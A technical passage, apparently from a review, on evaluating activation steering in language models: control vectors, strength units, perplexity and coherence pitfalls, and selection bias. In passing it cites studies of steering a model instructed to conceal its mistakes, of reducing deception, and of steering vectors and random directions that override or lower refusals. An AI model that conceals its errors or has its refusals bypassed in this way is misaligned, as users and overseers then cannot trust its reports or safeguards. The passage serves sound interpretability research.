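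Later researchers have used the fit to build better vectors. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused the published M and b and kept the subtraction. They also discarded every feature active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond most strongly to the start-of-text marker, because common features tended to dominate the comparison without being specific to the task. Their average score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for the original method, but results on the larger Gemma-2-9B were mixed. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes SAE-Targeted Steering as a general map from interventions to features, and cites a larger group of methods that build vectors from data for one task at a time.

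Features can also show how far a vector's influence spreads inside the model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered four models with 300 features each and calculated stability and collateral spread. Stability is high when a vector changes the logits in a similar way in every context. Collateral spread is the number of later features that moved by more than a set threshold, relative to the size of the change in the logits. Neither quantity identifies a fallback, because a vector that always pushed the model towards the same common words would count as very stable.

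### Distance from token frequencies

A more direct test for a fallback to common words is to compare the model's predictions with the token-frequency distribution. Stolfo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_freq(z) × log(P_freq(z) / P_model(z))

The sum runs over all tokens z, and D is zero when the two distributions are identical. An experimenter would calculate D at the same position for the unsteered, steered and control runs. If D falls as much with the controls as with the real vector, the drift is not specific to that vector.

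As with the token-frequency neurons, a falling D need not mean that the model gives common tokens more probability than rare ones. Suppose a language has three tokens with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model gives the rarest one a probability of 96% and the other two 2% each. D is then 2.6. If steering makes all three equally likely, D drops to 0.2, even though common tokens are no more likely than rare ones. Checking whether a token's gain in probability increases with its frequency is therefore also useful.

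In an early experiment, Turner and colleagues collected most of the data needed to check whether steering makes common words more likely in general. They compared the log-probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to about 500,000 tokens from 500 web documents, and averaged the change for each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times. The changes for most tokens roughly followed a bell curve, but a small group gained much more, as one would expect from a vector that raises the probability of a limited set of relevant words. The remaining step would be to plot these averages against token frequency.

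Token frequencies are easy to count when a model's training text is public. For other models, *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a substitute, which is to generate 1,000 sequences of 30 tokens from an empty prompt and average the model's predicted probabilities over all positions. The result describes the model's typical output, which may differ from its training text, especially after post-training.

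### Repetition within and between texts

Repetition is easier to measure. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, so a text stuck in a loop scores close to zero. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so only texts of similar length should be compared. Other measures count repeated sequences of words. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) limits repetition at several sequence lengths at once, including rates of at most 0.25 for single words and 0.2 for four-word sequences.

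Some repetition is normal in a conversation, so Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also measured it in unsteered conversations. They counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had occurred before. When they added a fixed compassion vector to Llama-3.3-70B, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns. A method that corrected tokens only where necessary, and in proportion to the need, kept this share stable.

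These measures can miss a default answer, because a model can give the same fluent reply to a hundred different prompts without any single reply being repetitive. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) address this by embedding each text and averaging the similarity between all pairs. But successful steering can also raise similarity, because texts about the same concept, such as weddings, resemble one another. At very high strength, for example, the London vector of Chalnev and colleagues produced little besides fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. Measuring how similar steered replies are to unsteered replies, or to replies under control vectors, would help distinguish a narrow version of the concept from a default answer.

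### Likelihood under the unsteered model

Another way to look for a return to the prior is to ask how likely the unsteered model finds the steered text. For a text of T tokens, the average cross-entropy is

H = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power H. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing from at each step, so predictable text has a low perplexity. The experimenter has to switch the steering off before scoring, since a steered model gives a high probability to the words the vector promotes. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) scored texts this way and found a mean perplexity of 2.27 for text generated without steering and 2.48 for text generated with ordinary steering.

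Herbster and colleagues used this measure on a model instructed to conceal its own mistakes. They steered it towards honesty and then scored its replies with the unsteered model under honest instructions. They used only the first 50 tokens because the replies differed in length. For comparison, they also scored the unsteered model's own replies under the honest instructions. With two of their three steering methods, cross-entropy was lowest near the settings that best balanced honesty and coherence, and they take this as support for those settings.

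In this experiment, though, the target behaviour is also the model's default, because an assistant with honest instructions usually gives honest answers. A low cross-entropy could mean either that the vector carries honesty or that the disturbance weakened the malicious instructions' influence and the model fell back on its assistant training. Likelihood alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but a comparison with a control vector could.

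Researchers also measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this with Wikipedia text for a model steered away from deception. At the highest strength, vectors built from the last token of the prompt gave perplexities of around 14, while vectors built from the model's responses gave 276 and 401. Random vectors left perplexity near its starting level. This test measures how much steering damages the model's predictions, not how generic its own writing has become. The results do show that a random vector can disturb a model much less than the real steering vector, in which case an estimate of the nonspecific effect based on the random vector is too low.

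### How low perplexity can reward blandness

Many steering papers use the perplexity of the generated text to measure how much steering harms it, and treat lower values as better. But perplexity also falls when a model produces more stock phrases. When Pletenev steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formal or complex language at moderate strength, perplexity fell to between 72% and 90% of its unsteered level, which Pletenev attributes to more generic phrasing. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, stronger steering reduced the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B's output by about 10%, and the paper suggests that steering may have made the text more coherent. Blander text would produce the same drop, so the result needs an accompanying measure of the text's variety.

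Loops make the problem worse because their low cross-entropy can hide damage to other texts in the average. Suppose unsteered texts have an average cross-entropy of 2.0. Steering raises it to 2.3 in nine texts out of ten, and the tenth collapses into a loop with a cross-entropy of 0.3. The new average is 2.1, an 11% rise in perplexity. Without the loop, the rise is 35%.

Pletenev encountered a similar case, in which a formality vector raised perplexity by only 15% although one text in ten had collapsed into repetition. To address this, the paper measures distortion as the absolute value of the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, so that both rises and falls count as changes. It also excludes any steering setting at which more than 5% of the texts are empty or have fewer than half of their four-word sequences unique. The distortion measure still relies on an average, so rises and falls in different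 texts can cancel out. Plotting the perplexities of individual texts would reveal this.

### What judges of fluency and style can detect

Because of these problems, many researchers ask another language model to rate the text. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark in which a judge model scores each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any scale gets zero.

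This scoring correctly gives zero to some kinds of generic text, since a loop of wedding words fails on fluency and a bland reply that doesn't mention weddings fails on the concept. But if the model tends to express the concept anyway, as with politeness, a default reply can get full marks. The main results compare steering methods with prompting and further training but include no random vectors, so the scores measure how well each method works without separating specific from nonspecific effects. Across 500 concepts, prompting scored 0.89 on average, and steering with a difference of averages scored 0.24. The combined score also hides why a method fails, so it helps to see the three parts separately.

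Macocco and colleagues checked a similar judge against people, who rated 1,200 texts without knowing how a model had produced them. Agreement was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following instructions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The type-token ratio tracked the judge's fluency ratings more closely than perplexity did, which suggests that repetition accounts for much of what the judge penalized. However, fluency ratings don't measure whether text is generic, so a well-written default, such as the invented software developer Alex Carter, might still get full marks.

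Steering also changes text in ways that leave it fluent. Adarsh and colleagues had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers on 15 traits of discourse, such as formality, use of evidence and contradiction. They steered three models towards or away from eleven behaviours and found statistically significant changes in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and trait. These changes correlated only weakly with perplexity, at most 0.38.

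These are total effects, since the comparison is with unsteered text, but the pattern suggests which effects are nonspecific. Ambiguity rose significantly in 94% of the tests and contradiction in 91%, although the behaviours ranged from seeking wealth to endorsing utilitarianism. A change that appears whatever the vector is meant to do probably comes from the disturbance itself. Reasoning depth rose in Qwen and fell in Llama and Gemma, so a disturbance does not necessarily affect every model the same way. Random vectors would test for nonspecific effects more directly, because eleven vectors built by the same method could share a flaw.

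### The problem with scoring only coherent outputs

Discarding incoherent texts and scoring only the rest can reverse the apparent effect of steering. Suppose a steered model produces 1,000 texts, of which 400 are coherent, and 120 of those mention the concept. The success rate is 30% of the coherent texts or 12% of all texts. If the unsteered model mentions the concept in 15% of its texts, steering appears to double the rate when only coherent texts are scored, but to reduce it when all texts are included.

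The higher figure can arise even if the vector does nothing useful. Suppose 400 of the prompts are easy and lead the unsteered model to mention the concept 30% of the time, while the other 600 are hard and do so only 5% of the time. The unsteered total is 120 + 30 = 150 texts, or 15%. If a vector turns every reply to a hard prompt into nonsense and leaves the replies to the easy prompts unchanged, the rate among the coherent texts is 120 out of 400, or 30%. The rate rises because the hard prompts have dropped out of the sample, not because steering has added the concept to any text.

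Counting all texts avoids this error but can introduce the opposite one. If the 600 incoherent texts count as failures, the vector's score includes a penalty for damage that any push of that size might have caused. Scoring control vectors the same way helps. If a control also leaves 400 texts coherent and 40 of them mention the concept, the real vector's rate is three times the control's, whether the experimenter counts all texts (12% against 4%) or only coherent ones (30% against 10%). If the two vectors leave different numbers of texts coherent, these comparisons can disagree, so an experimenter should report both rates and the share of coherent texts for each vector.

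Researchers handle degenerate text in different ways. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* includes it in its success measure. Chalnev and colleagues also keep it in the calculation, multiplying the topic score by the coherence score. Herbster and colleagues filter settings instead of individual texts. They choose the layer and strength with the highest score for honesty or compassion among those that keep at least 90% of normal coherence. This avoids dropping difficult prompts, but the best of many settings will look somewhat better than it is, because luck affects which one scores highest. Wu and colleagues reduce this bias by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and reporting the score on the other half.

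Selection can also affect attempts to repair a steered text. Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector to cancel unwanted changes in discourse, and it restored the original rating in 78% of cases. They had picked texts in which steering moved a rating from one end of the scale to the other, then tried increasing strengths until the rating returned. Some of those extreme ratings were probably due to chance in a single text or judgement, and some would have returned to normal in any new attempt. Repeating the procedure with a random second vector would show how many ratings return without the intended correction.

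## Choosing the strength and the layer

Steering a model too weakly leaves its text unchanged, while steering it too strongly produces repetition or nonsense. The useful range in between depends on the model, the layer and the vector, so the experimenter has to search for it. A careless search can produce an apparent effect by itself.

### What a raw coefficient leaves out

The steering formula h ← h + αv adds a push of length |α| × ‖v‖ to the residual stream h. The push's effective strength depends on how this length compares with ‖h‖, the norm of the residual stream, so α alone doesn't determine it. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that ‖h‖ grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2-XL, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. A push half as long as the residual stream near the input would be only about a sixteenth as long if the same push were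 applied near the output.

Differences between models can be larger still. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the two models' feature vectors. But its steering formula divides each feature vector by its length, so larger residual stream activations in Gemma seem a more likely reason.

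A coefficient that works in one model may therefore have no visible effect in another. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), Gemma-3-1B still wrote a generic story about driving to a funeral when the researchers steered it towards finance at a coefficient of 5. After they adjusted the coefficient to each model's activations, all four model families they tested showed substantial steering.

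A range of coefficients that works at one layer can also degrade the output at another. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried coefficients of up to 20 on 100 features related to refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Steering failed to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points for 12 features at layer 20 and 27 features at layer 22. At layer 24, so much of the output degenerated that they left the layer out of their main analysis. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead found that large coefficients did the most harm in the early layers of a Gemma 2 2B model, so a layer's depth alone does not show how much steering it can tolerate.

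### Three ways to equalize the push

Researchers have used three other units of strength:

| Unit of strength | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the residual-stream norm | The length of the push relative to the activation | How strongly later layers respond |
| Change in the output distribution | How far predictions move on a chosen set of prompts | How far they move on other prompts, and whether they get worse |
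| Rise in loss | How much worse the model predicts a chosen text | Changes that do not affect that text |

The first replaces α with a fraction c:

h ← h + c‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, so at c = 0.2 the push is a fifth as long as the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* recalculates ‖h‖ at every token. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides by an average length instead, so tokens with short activations receive a relatively larger push.

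*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues against using the full norm as the unit. At the layers it steered, activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, so a push with c = 1 would have been about seven times as large as any contrast in the data. Fractions of the norm can avoid this problem, since c ≈ 0.15 gives the same push as the raw vector. The raw vector can also serve as a check on strength. Since v is the difference between two averages, α = 1 moves an activation as far as the distance between the two sets of prompts, and much larger values go beyond anything the prompts produced.

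Equal fractions can still disturb a model by unequal amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore measure the change in the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token distributions. They average it over neutral prompts and call the result κ. For small pushes,

κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. If vᵀFv is nine times as large for one vector as for another of the same length, the first changes the predictions nine times as much. The second has to be three times as long to match it.

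Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector's strength until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change. In Qwen3-14B, random vectors at this κ still produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Matching the disturbance does not remove the nonspecific effect, but it makes the estimate fairer. They also found that the effect is not proportional to the square root of κ, so results at one value cannot be extrapolated to another. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) sets the strength by using the same divergence to limit how far steering may move the output distribution.

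The third unit is the rise in the model's loss, or prediction error, on ordinary text, which Chalnev and colleagues used to scale their 50,000 vectors. If a model's probabilities matched the frequencies in that text exactly, the rise in loss would equal the divergence from the unsteered model:

average of −log p_steered − average of −log p = average of log(p / p_steered)

Real models do not match the text exactly, and post-training can move them further from it, so a vector that pushed a chatbot back towards ordinary web text could lower its loss on that text while completely changing its replies. The divergence is never negative, so it would show this as a change, whereas the loss would show an improvement. Loss is therefore a poor unit for an experimenter who suspects that the model is returning to its pretraining prior.

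The choice of unit can change which settings count as comparable. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a vector built from prompts raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 7.3 at a strength of 1, while one built from responses raised it to 8 at a strength of 0.5. Matching by loss would therefore pair the first vector at 1 with the second at a little under 0.5. A practical compromise is to search in fractions of the norm, which take little compute to calculate, and then match the control vectors by divergence.

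### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector v to an activation turns the activation towards v and usually makes it longer. For example, if v and the activation both have length 10 and are at right angles, the result has length 14.1 and is at 45 degrees to v. If the activation already points along v, its length doubles to 20 and its direction stays the same.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the change in an activation's direction from the change in its length. They set the cosine of the angle between the activation and v to a target γ, then choose the length independently. If the activation starts at a right angle to v, adding enough of v to reach γ lengthens the activation by a factor of 1 / √(1 − γ²), an increase of 5% at γ = 0.3 and 40% at γ = 0.7.

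Across seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, simple classifiers detected the concept almost equally well when all activations had the same length. Classifiers using only the length did little better than chance. Angle therefore carried most of the information about the concepts, but length affected how much steering raised perplexity. At γ = 0.7, steering at the original length sharply increased perplexity on ordinary text. Making the activation 20% longer at the same angle cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while task scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

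Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. They steered only one layer in each model, at 75% of its depth, so the best length may differ at other layers. Still, the result shows that two interventions can express a concept about equally but damage the model by different amounts. Reporting the average change in angle and length for both the real vector and the controls helps, because the coefficient alone doesn't determine either change.

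### An apparent law of scale

The choice of unit, layer and strength can create a scientific finding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited four reported similarities between language models and brains, using 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its main experiment tested whether larger models are easier to steer towards a concept.

For each concept, they averaged the activations from a few sentences about it and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. They first steered with the raw vector, using one coefficient and one layer, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew steadily with size, as if steerability emerged in larger models. However, the raw vector's length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual-stream norm, with no clear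 relation to model size, so the same coefficient was a different intervention in each model.

They then expressed strength as a fraction of the norm and introduced a stricter specificity test, at first with eight concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. To pass, a concept had to meet three conditions:

- Its vector raises the log-probability of its own words relative to those of its partner.
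- The partner's vector has the opposite effect.
- Random vectors do not produce the effect.

Comparing two concepts removes any disturbance that affects both sets of words equally. The random vectors are still necessary, since a disturbed model might favour "Paris" over "Tokyo" only because "Paris" is more likely by default.

With this measure, the effect rose with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate strength and then fell, much as it does for most tokens in the simplified model of steering. The same strength can therefore be below the peak for one model and above it for another. At a strength equal to the full norm and a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the pass rates from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Someone could mistake these rates for evidence that steerability collapses in larger models.

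Wu, Zhao and Chen then expanded the test to 24 concepts and chose the layer and strength separately for each model. They tried 15 combinations on three quarters of the concepts, chose the one with the largest average effect, and tested it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this until each quarter had been the test group once. The pass rates were now 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The effect increased by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so there was no longer a clear trend.

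Without held-out concepts, the best of many settings can look considerably better than it is by luck. Suppose a vector has no effect at all, and each of 15 settings is measured once, with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest measurement will be about 3.5 points on average, but the same setting will average zero on new concepts.

Wu, Zhao and Chen's interval allows a moderate increase in steerability with model size, so they do not claim that steerability is constant. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. The Qwen3 models also come from separate training runs and may differ in more than size. Earlier steering research had not reported that steerability emerges with scale, so they do not claim to have refuted an established result. They also caution that equal fractions of the norm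 may not have equal functional effects.

The cause of the original trend is less clear. With the paired-concept measure, none of the four combinations of units and method of choosing a setting showed a significant trend. The paper concludes that the trend required raw units, the first-token measure and a fixed setting together. But with this measure, raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which is weak evidence that changing the measure alone removed the trend.

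The selected settings may also be unsuitable for generating text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Paris vector at 0.2 of the norm produced a fluent story with the Eiffel Tower in it, while at 0.35 it produced "Parisian" over and over. The search began at 0.25 and picked the setting with the largest effect, regardless of coherence. For every model, the chosen layer was the deepest one searched, at about 80% of the model's depth, so a later layer might have worked better.

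The audit's other experiments are reason for similar caution about ablation. When Wu, Zhao and Chen chose neurons by their estimated effect on the loss, ablating "Chinese" neurons selectively harmed Chinese in all 17 models, but ablating "English" neurons selectively harmed English in only 5. When they chose neurons by how active they were, each language was selectively harmed in 7 of 9 models. In contrast, they could read a rough world map from every model's activations without intervening.

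### How wide the usable range is

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features at factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU stayed fairly stable for all 29 features between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside that range. These numbers apply only to that model and those features.

Steering in this range had unintended effects even when test scores were good. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised a gender-bias score by 10%, but it also raised an age-bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature changed how often the model chose anti-immigration answers by about 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration. The study did not report random vectors for comparison, so some of these changes may not have been specific to the features.

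The range also depends on the task. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries by 13 models at strengths from −5 to 5. Above a strength of 2 in either direction, quality fell as the models first invented facts that suited the steering direction and then, at higher strengths, repeated words associated with it. Ivgi and colleagues saw the same order in unsteered models that ran out of knowledge. In the steered summaries, however, the content of both the invented facts and the repetition came from the vector, so the collapse was not simply a return to generic text.

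For Llama 8B, sentiment steering preserved summary quality at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Toxicity steering damaged summaries at strengths above 1, but toxic words generally appeared only above 2, by which point the summaries were already damaged. This may happen whenever post-training has given the model a strong default against the target behaviour.

Braun and colleagues found that larger models tolerated strong steering better. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal test of Gemma 3 models, suggests that this tolerance does not always widen the usable range of steering strengths. Its author steered the models towards saying that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl, and the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used only a few factual questions and five coding problems, and the author suspects the result is mainly due to larger models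 recalling facts more robustly. Overriding a fact is also harder than changing a tone, so this result does not contradict the audit.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting

These results support the following procedure:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, one for building the vector, one for choosing the setting and one for the final test.
2. On the second set, try several layers and a range of strengths with both signs. Run the unsteered model and all the controls alongside.
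3. Set a limit on lost coherence or capability in advance. Among the settings within it, choose the one with the largest specific effect.
4. Fix the layer and strength, then run the real vector and every control at the same setting on the test set.
5. Report the results at all strengths, including those that did not work.

Choosing by the total effect in the third step would be risky when the target is a default answer, because the search would favour strengths at which almost any intervention produces that answer.

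*How Far Can You Steer?* followed a similar procedure with seven behaviours in four models, although it chose settings by their total effect and ran the controls afterwards. The average gain was almost the same on new data as on the selection data. Capability was harder to preserve. With a limit of one percentage point on the loss in three standard tests, only 9 of 24 settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did.

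Even the three-point limit protected only the abilities it covered. Accuracy on a mathematics test it did not cover fell by about 10 points on average, though most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. The best layers were at 35% to 52% of the model's depth in Llama and Mistral models and at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. Both ranges are shallower than the 80% in the audit, so there is no standard layer to use.

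Testing both signs gives a quick check for nonspecific effects. Half the difference between the results for +v and −v is the part that reverses with the sign. Their average minus the unsteered result is the part that both signs share. The table applies this to the same paper's ratings of free-form replies, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | −v | No steering | +v | Reverses with the sign | Shared by both signs |
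|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | about 0 | +0.22 |

Steering controlled sycophancy, but it raised hallucination with either +v or −v. Testing only +v would have made the hallucination vector look successful. The split between the effect that depends on the sign and the effect shared by both signs is only approximate, because the researchers chose the strength for each sign separately, and a score near the end of its scale can also produce a shared effect.

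Controls at the same strengths can also correct a misleading difference between steering with a vector and steering with its opposite. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. At a strength of 16, a random vector alone lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to no steering, the real vector raised the measure by 17.1 points and its opposite lowered it by 24.4, so steering away from social events looked more effective. Relative to the random vector, the changes were +23.7 and −17.8, so steering towards them looked more effective. The experiment used only one random vector, so the exact correction is uncertain.

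Equal and opposite pushes can also fail in different ways. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steered a Qwen model with three features at once. At strengths of +500 and −500, the activations became about 1.5 times as long and turned by similar angles. The positive push put the target words into 89% of completions, including completions of unrelated prompts. The negative push reduced the text to placeholders, but an automatic check for degenerate text flagged only 4% of it. Reading a few outputs at each strength would catch this failure.

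The average at each strength can also hide differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the response over strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and separately counts the prompts that steering moves in the wrong direction. If a vector raises the log-odds of the target by 1 on 70 prompts and lowers them by 1 on 30, the average gain is 0.4, the same as if it had raised them by 0.4 on every prompt.

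## Choosing control directions

After fixing the layer and strength, the experimenter needs control vectors to run at the same setting. What the experimenter can learn from a control depends on what it has in common with the real vector. Some controls share only its length, while others are derived from similar prompts by the same method. The table lists six kinds, roughly from most lenient to strictest.

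| Control | How to build it | What could still explain a stronger effect of the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random direction | Draw random numbers and rescale them to the real vector's length | It lies along directions that the model uses, whatever they mean |
| Covariance-matched random direction | Draw it with the same spread and correlations as real activations | It carries some coherent content, not necessarily the intended concept |
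| Shuffled-label vector | Swap the two texts in about half of the pairs, then average as usual | Anything that consistently separates the two sets of texts, such as length |
| Random SAE feature | Use the direction of a feature unrelated to the behaviour | It comes from prompts that resemble the test prompts |
| Unrelated-contrast vector | Build it like the real one, from texts that differ in something irrelevant | Many concepts near the intended one would do the same |
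| Rival-concept vector | Build it like the real one, for a competing concept | A flaw in the texts used for the real vector |

### Why random directions can be too weak

Taking d independent numbers from a bell curve and rescaling the resulting vector gives a random direction in d dimensions. The squares of its cosines with the d axes add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. The typical cosine with any fixed direction is therefore 1/√d. Three of the four models in *How Far Can You Steer?* have 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. A random direction practically never has a cosine of 0.1 in these models, because that is more than six standard deviations from the average. In Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 for 320 random directions, which matches the formula.

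A random direction thus contains almost nothing of the intended concept, as a control should, but it also contains very little of anything else the model uses. Suppose the later layers respond to only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions. On average, a random vector has about 10% of its squared length (400/4,096) in those dimensions, which corresponds to about 31% of its length. A vector built from real activations may lie almost entirely within them, so at equal length it would perturb the later layers about three times as strongly.

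Turner and colleagues added a random vector to GPT-2-XL that was as long as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, and the continuations of "I think you're" looked much like ordinary ones. At ten times that length, the random vector did shift the text (the model began to refer to Shrek as "she"), but the text remained about as coherent as before. In Qwen-14B-Chat, random vectors mostly produced a rephrasing of the model's usual reply, if they changed anything, while vectors of the same length trained to change its later activations as much as possible could override its refusals.

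Normal-looking text can hide a disturbance, however. In GPT-2-XL, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did.

Random directions have also lowered refusal rates in several open models, and they can affect medical models too. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones. The random vectors alone could considerably shift F1, a score that combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its positive answers that are right. In CheXOne, the results for all three chosen vectors fell within or near the random range, whereas in MedGemma a vector built from text about pneumonia clearly exceeded it. The researchers kept the threshold for a positive answer fixed, so any push that raised or lowered a model's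 scores for all the X-rays together would have changed F1 without improving the diagnosis.

Random vectors' main disadvantage as controls is that they disturb the model's predictions less than the real vector does, which can be corrected by making them longer until the disturbances match. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj made one of three controls this way, using 48 prompts about other behaviours, and all three had near-zero effects. Luo and colleagues' matched random vectors, by contrast, had about a quarter of the real vector's effect on the model's preference between two answers (1.12 against 4.23).

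The sign check gives a different estimate of the nonspecific effect in the same experiment. Reversing the real vector produced −3.90, so the part that both signs share is (4.23 − 3.90) / 2, or about 0.17. The estimate is therefore either 1.12 or 0.17, depending on which directions count as comparable. The effect of Luo and colleagues' real vector is much larger than both figures, but a weaker vector might pass one check and fail the other.

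### Matching the spread of real activations

A puzzle about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how much a weak baseline can distort a result. An SAE reconstructs an activation from its features, and the reconstruction always differs a little from the original. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation.

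This looked like a serious defect in SAEs, but Gurnee also considered that the random baseline might be the problem, since real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A reader of the post suggested that later layers may respond to the activation's components along particular directions and filter out small components as noise. A random vector would change each of these components only slightly, while an equally long vector concentrated on a few of these directions would change those components enough to have an effect.

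Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a better baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two members of each pair as a direction. The covariance describes how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. These directions changed the predictions more than plain random ones did, and generally about as much as the SAE errors, so most of the apparent defect had come from the earlier baseline. The match was close at layer 6 and looser at some other layers.

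Subtracting two artificial activations also avoids a flaw in an earlier baseline, which used the direction from the current activation x to a random activation y. That direction, y − x, contains −x, so moving along it partly erases information the model has taken from the prompt. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions disturbed the model more than their corrected ones. Ordinary steering adds a vector without subtracting x, so a control that contains −x would overstate the nonspecific effect.

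Covariance matching fails in models where a few dimensions take very large values. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1. A typical draw has a value of about 100 or −100 in the large dimension and a length of 64 in all the others combined, so its cosine with the large dimension is about 0.84 or −0.84. Twenty such controls would nearly all point along one direction or its opposite. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports this problem in Llama and Qwen models, the two families that researchers steer most often. Its remedy is to divide every dimension by its standard deviation before computing directions, and to leave out the few tokens that attract extreme activations. The paper was testing geometry rather than behaviour, but control vectors drawn in the same way would have the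 same problem.

Luo and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea and drew controls from the eight directions along which activations varied most. The cosines of these controls with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard deviation would be 1/√8, or 0.35, if the real vector lay entirely within those eight directions, so nearly all of it did. The top 5% of these controls had effects above 3.84, compared with 2.35 for plain random directions at the same disturbance. Some of the difference probably came from the concept itself, since 8% of the controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. Controls drawn from the directions that a model uses are a stricter test, but they are also more likely to contain the concept being tested.

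### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label vector keeps everything about the construction except the link between the texts and the concept. If dᵢ is the difference between the activations for the two texts in pair i, the control is

v_shuffled = (1/n) × Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The result is then rescaled to match the real vector. If the real vector beats such controls, its effect doesn't come merely from the topic of the prompts, the choice of token or the averaging. But shuffling breaks up every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. If all the sycophantic examples were also longer, the shuffled vectors would lose the length difference together with the sycophancy, and the comparison could not tell which one mattered.

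These controls can also retain much of the real vector's direction. A quarter of Luo and colleagues' 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four produced a larger effect than the real vector, and their cosines with it were between 0.80 and 0.93.

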